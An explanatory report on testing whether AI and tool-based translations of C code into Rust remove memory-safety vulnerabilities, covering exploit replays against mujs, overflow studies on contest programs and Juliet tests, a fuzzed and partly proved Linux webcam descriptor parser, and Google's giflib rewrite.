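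They judged that the translation had eliminated 14 vulnerabilities and mitigated 4 others, in which a different kind of failure had replaced the memory corruption. Two were still present, and both could crash the interpreter by exhausting its stack.

| Result of the exploit in the Rust release build | Eliminated | Mitigated | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled error or JavaScript exception | 4 | 0 | 0 |
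| Stack exhausted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Out of memory | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is good evidence that safe Rust stops memory corruption, but the replays alone would not have supported these verdicts. The exploit for CVE-2018-5759 ran without an error in an ordinary build even though the flaw was still there. The Rust parser has no limit on how deeply expressions can nest, but the exploit nested deeply enough to exhaust the stack only in a build with AddressSanitizer, which left less stack available. A tester should also try stronger versions of each exploit.

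CVE-2016-9108, the overflow that panics only in a debug build, is in the mujs code for regular expressions. A regular expression can specify how many times a pattern repeats, as in `a{5}`. mujs reads this number one digit at a time, multiplying the total by 10 before adding the next digit, and the C checks the size only at the end. By then a long number may have wrapped to a negative value, which passes the check. The Rust does the same arithmetic, and its release build finishes without an error. The count is still wrong, but bounds checks and a conversion to an 8-bit number keep it from corrupting memory. The other 19 exploits gave the same result in both builds. Testers should replay exploits on the build that users will receive, since a debug build can catch overflows that a release build misses.

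If the translation is incomplete, an exploit can also fail because it stops at a broken feature before it reaches the fault. This translation passed 170 of 218 tests that Reboot had not seen, and 77% of the official JavaScript conformance tests that the original mujs passes. The exploit for CVE-2020-24343 ended in an unrelated JavaScript exception, so the evidence for that fix comes from the code. The C garbage collector could free an object too early, and the Rust replaces it with reference counting. Running a harmless variant of each exploit first would show whether the Rust supports the features that the exploit needs.

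The researchers also warn that the model may have known the public fixes. In CVE-2019-11413, the C code doesn't limit recursion when it matches a regular expression, but the Rust translation stops at a depth of 1,024. The model may have remembered the fix or added a sensible limit on its own, so translations of private code with no published fixes could do worse.

### Overflows in contest programs

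Most programs have no list of exploits, so a tester has to find the flaws first. *SafeTrans* does this with ESBMC, a model checker that explores a C program's possible states up to a limit. ESBMC reported 10,375 flaws in 2,653 programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contests. Of these flaws, 2,859 were arithmetic overflows. Some occur only on input that a contest would probably never supply, such as -192 for what appears to be a length.

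Six models from 2024 translated the programs: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Codestral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The paper's first version concluded that the translations mitigated every type of flaw. The 2026 revision is less favourable. It explains that ESBMC's results for complex programs don't always include a complete run that a tester could repeat on the Rust translation. The researchers therefore ran Miri and two static analysers, Rudra and RAPx, which found nothing. They then examined translations by hand, but only for overflows and null pointers, because they could not examine every program this way.

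*SafeTrans* reports from a manual analysis that overflow flaws often survive translation. It doesn't state how many translations the researchers examined or how many had surviving overflows, so readers can't calculate a rate.

This finding is consistent with the clean reports from the tools, because wrapping is not undefined behaviour in Rust. Only 0.15% of the correct translations used methods such as `checked_add`. Not every surviving overflow needs fixing, so the tester has to check whether the value is used as a size or an index.

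In the null-pointer case, GPT-4o introduced a new error while translating a B+ tree, a data structure common in databases. One C loop counts down to shift entries and make room for a new one. The Rust loop runs over the range `num_keys..insertion_point`, which is empty when the first number is larger, so it never shifts anything. A null pointer stayed in the table, and a later search followed it and crashed. Replaying the C program's known exploits might not find an error like this, because the C program doesn't have it.

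### Translators that keep the fault

Translators that leave unsafe code in place have a much worse record. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested four such translators on 116 C programs from Juliet, a test suite from the US standards institute NIST. Each program has a known memory bug, such as a buffer overflow, a use after free or a double free (freeing the same memory twice).

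The four tools produced 464 Rust programs, of which 342 did not compile at first. A language model repaired all but 51. For the remaining 413, Chen and colleagues ran AddressSanitizer on the C and the Rust and compared the error reports. They inspected the code by hand when a bug was hard to trigger, such as one that occurs only when memory runs out.

| Translator | How it works | Original bug gone | New bugs |
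|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust-analyze | C2Rust, then static analysis | 39 of 87 | 52 |
| Crown | C2Rust, then static analysis | 4 of 105 | 11 |
| C2SaferRust | C2Rust, then a language model | 84 of 105 | 8 |
| FLOURINE | A language model translates the C directly | 109 of 116 | 6 |

In total, 236 programs lost their original bug and 177 kept it. Crown goes back to raw pointers when a function is too complex for its analysis. In one use-after-free case, following a pointer to a depth of two was enough to cause this. C2SaferRust restores C2Rust's version of a function if its own version still doesn't compile after five attempts, which brings back the original bug.

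Of the 77 new bugs, 46 involve panics that can cross from Rust into C. After a panic, Rust normally works back through the calling functions and cleans up after each one. Chen and colleagues count it as undefined behaviour if this process reaches a C function. Since version 1.81, released in 2024, Rust stops the program at an ordinary C boundary instead, so this danger mainly concerns older compilers. The study also counts some of these panics as fixes, because they prevent the original memory error.

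Other new bugs are plain memory errors. In one FLOURINE translation, the Rust code passes a buffer to a string type that frees it automatically, and then frees the buffer again. The prompt had specified safe Rust without raw pointers.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that a program is free of memory errors because it is written in Rust. They don't contradict the mujs results, because Reboot produced no `unsafe` blocks. The Juliet programs are also small and artificial, and Chen and colleagues report that the tools could not parse real projects such as OpenSSL. All four tools date from May 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to newer coding agents.

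### A Linux video parser

When someone plugs in a webcam, it sends the computer a descriptor, a block of bytes that lists its video formats and frame sizes. Linux's parser for these descriptors has had two serious memory errors, one made public in 2008 and the other in 2024. Attackers used the second, CVE-2024-53104, to unlock phones. The parser goes through the descriptor twice, first to count the entries and allocate memory, and then to write the entries into that memory. If it writes more entries than it counted, the extra ones go past the end of the allocation.

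*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote this parser in safe Rust and tested the result. The team copied the parsing code out of the kernel unchanged, including both passes. If the test version had used a very large buffer instead, the 2024 error could not have occurred in it, and the error's absence from the Rust version would not have shown that the rewrite removed it.

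A fuzzer then gave the same bytes to both versions and compared the results field by field. After the team fixed one mismatch in the port, the fuzzer found no differences in 54,019 executions. Those executions covered 93% of the edges, the possible jumps from one stretch of code to the next. That coverage is high, but the number of runs is small, and taking a jump once doesn't test every value that could pass through it.

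One mismatch arose because the team had compiled the C without the kernel's `-fno-strict-overflow` flag. The parser calculates a frame's size by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height, using signed 32-bit arithmetic, and dividing by 8. A large frame makes the product overflow. With the flag, the product wraps; without it, Clang optimised the calculation differently.

For example, a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 16 bits each gives a product of 2³¹. With the flag, this wraps to -2,147,483,648, and dividing by 8 gives -268,435,456. Without the flag, a compiler can assume the product of three positive numbers is positive, divide by shifting the bits, and get 268,435,456. Rebuilding the C with the kernel's flags removed the mismatch. Changing the Rust instead would have made it match the test build but not the kernel.

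The team then looked at the frame size itself and found that both versions calculated it incorrectly. At 32 bits per pixel, the frame in the example needs 536,870,912 bytes. That is exactly 2³² bits, which wraps to 0, so both versions would record a size of 0. Klaus found that this caused no memory error, because the code that copies frames takes its limit from the memory actually allocated. But a size of 0 makes video buffer setup fail, and can cause a more serious failure on kernels that treat warnings as fatal.

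Another developer had reported the same defect ten days earlier. While reviewing that developer's patch, the team found that it still allowed a size of zero in one case, and Klaus submitted a further series of patches. No comparison between the two versions could have found this defect, but a simple test could have found it by calculating the size in 64-bit arithmetic and checking that the recorded size is at least as large.

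The kernel code the team copied already contained fixes for both vulnerabilities, so the fuzzing had not shown that the test could detect such a fault. The team added a build option that reintroduces the mismatch between counting and writing in both the C and Rust versions. On the same input, the C version wrote past the end of its heap allocation, which AddressSanitizer reported, and the Rust version panicked.

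This control is worth copying because it checks whether the test can detect a known fault. If the C version had run without a report, the earlier runs without differences would have been much weaker evidence. But the team knew where this fault was and what it looked like, so one successful control doesn't measure how many unknown faults the fuzzer would find. Planting several different faults, preferably without telling the people who run the tests, would give a better estimate.

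### Recording intended departures

The team also tagged and documented every place where the Rust departs from the C. Without such a record, a tester who finds a difference can't tell whether the translator intended it. A record for `mid` might look like this, assuming that its owner has asked for correct averages:

| Inputs | C | Rust | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | Reads `limit` as the second element | Panics | The second element doesn't exist |
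| i = 0, and the sum doesn't fit in an `int` | Usually returns a wrapped average | Returns the true average | The owner approved the correction |

The tester can turn the first column into code. For inputs that match an entry, the test requires the recorded Rust behaviour, and for all others it requires equal output. The conditions should be narrow. If the second entry covered every element above a million, the test would no longer compare the two versions on many ordinary sums. Counting the test inputs that match each entry also helps, because an entry that no input matches is untested.

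Google's rewrite of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, shows why someone has to investigate each difference. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents it as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities with help from AI. According to a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), Gemini translated about 3,000 lines of C, but people had to correct some of the code, especially where Rust and C exchange pointers.

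The engineers compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and required bit-identical images. They also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million iterations, which exposed two faults in the original C: a mishandled edge case in decompression and an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced.

Google had already put the Rust version into production when outside researchers reported the write as CVE-2026-26740. The results on real files were good evidence of compatibility, but the fuzzer found the inputs that mattered for security.

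Google also removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced delays. Any remaining unsafe code at the boundary with C is therefore more important to check, because the sandbox no longer isolates errors there. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

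### Proving the absence of undefined behaviour

Fuzzing covers only the inputs the fuzzer tries. If a translation is entirely in safe Rust, the compiler rules out many of the memory errors that fuzzing can miss. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translator that puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of each Rust module. The compiler then rejects any `unsafe` block, and the translator tries again. This check would have stopped the double free in the FLOURINE translation. However, functions that C code calls often need an unsafe wrapper to handle raw pointers, and those wrappers need their own tests and review.

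Klaus's team also converted the Rust parser into a form they could reason about in the Lean proof assistant. They wanted to prove two properties. The first is that, on every input, the parser returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, and never has undefined behaviour. The team has proved this, though much of it already follows from the parser being safe Rust.

The second property is that the parser never panics on a well-formed descriptor. This is harder to prove and more informative, since a parser that always panicked would satisfy the first property. The team has proved the central part, that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass writes, which rules out the fault behind CVE-2024-53104. As of August 2026, the team still had to prove four lemmas that connect the parser's position in the bytes to the structure of the descriptor.

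An AI prover showed that the team's first version of the counting lemma was false because a running total had no upper limit and could overflow. The team then added limits that valid descriptors already satisfy. Lean checks every proof the AI writes, as Rocq does for R2C2.

Even the complete proof would not show that the parser gives the right answer. A frame size of zero is compatible with both properties.

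The proof also relies on the code underneath the parser. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which let safe code trigger undefined behaviour. Forbidding `unsafe` in a translation does not remove it from the libraries the translation uses, so testers have to keep the Rust toolchain up to date and rerun the exploits after each update.

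Klaus treats a panic on malformed input as the intended replacement for an out-of-bounds write, but an attacker can send a server the same bad input repeatedly. A message on Openwall (2026) describes a search for bugs in Rust code that had confirmed 63 findings, including panics, by reproducing each one in a running program. Tests of a server should therefore check that it can still answer the next valid request after an exploit makes the Rust code panic.
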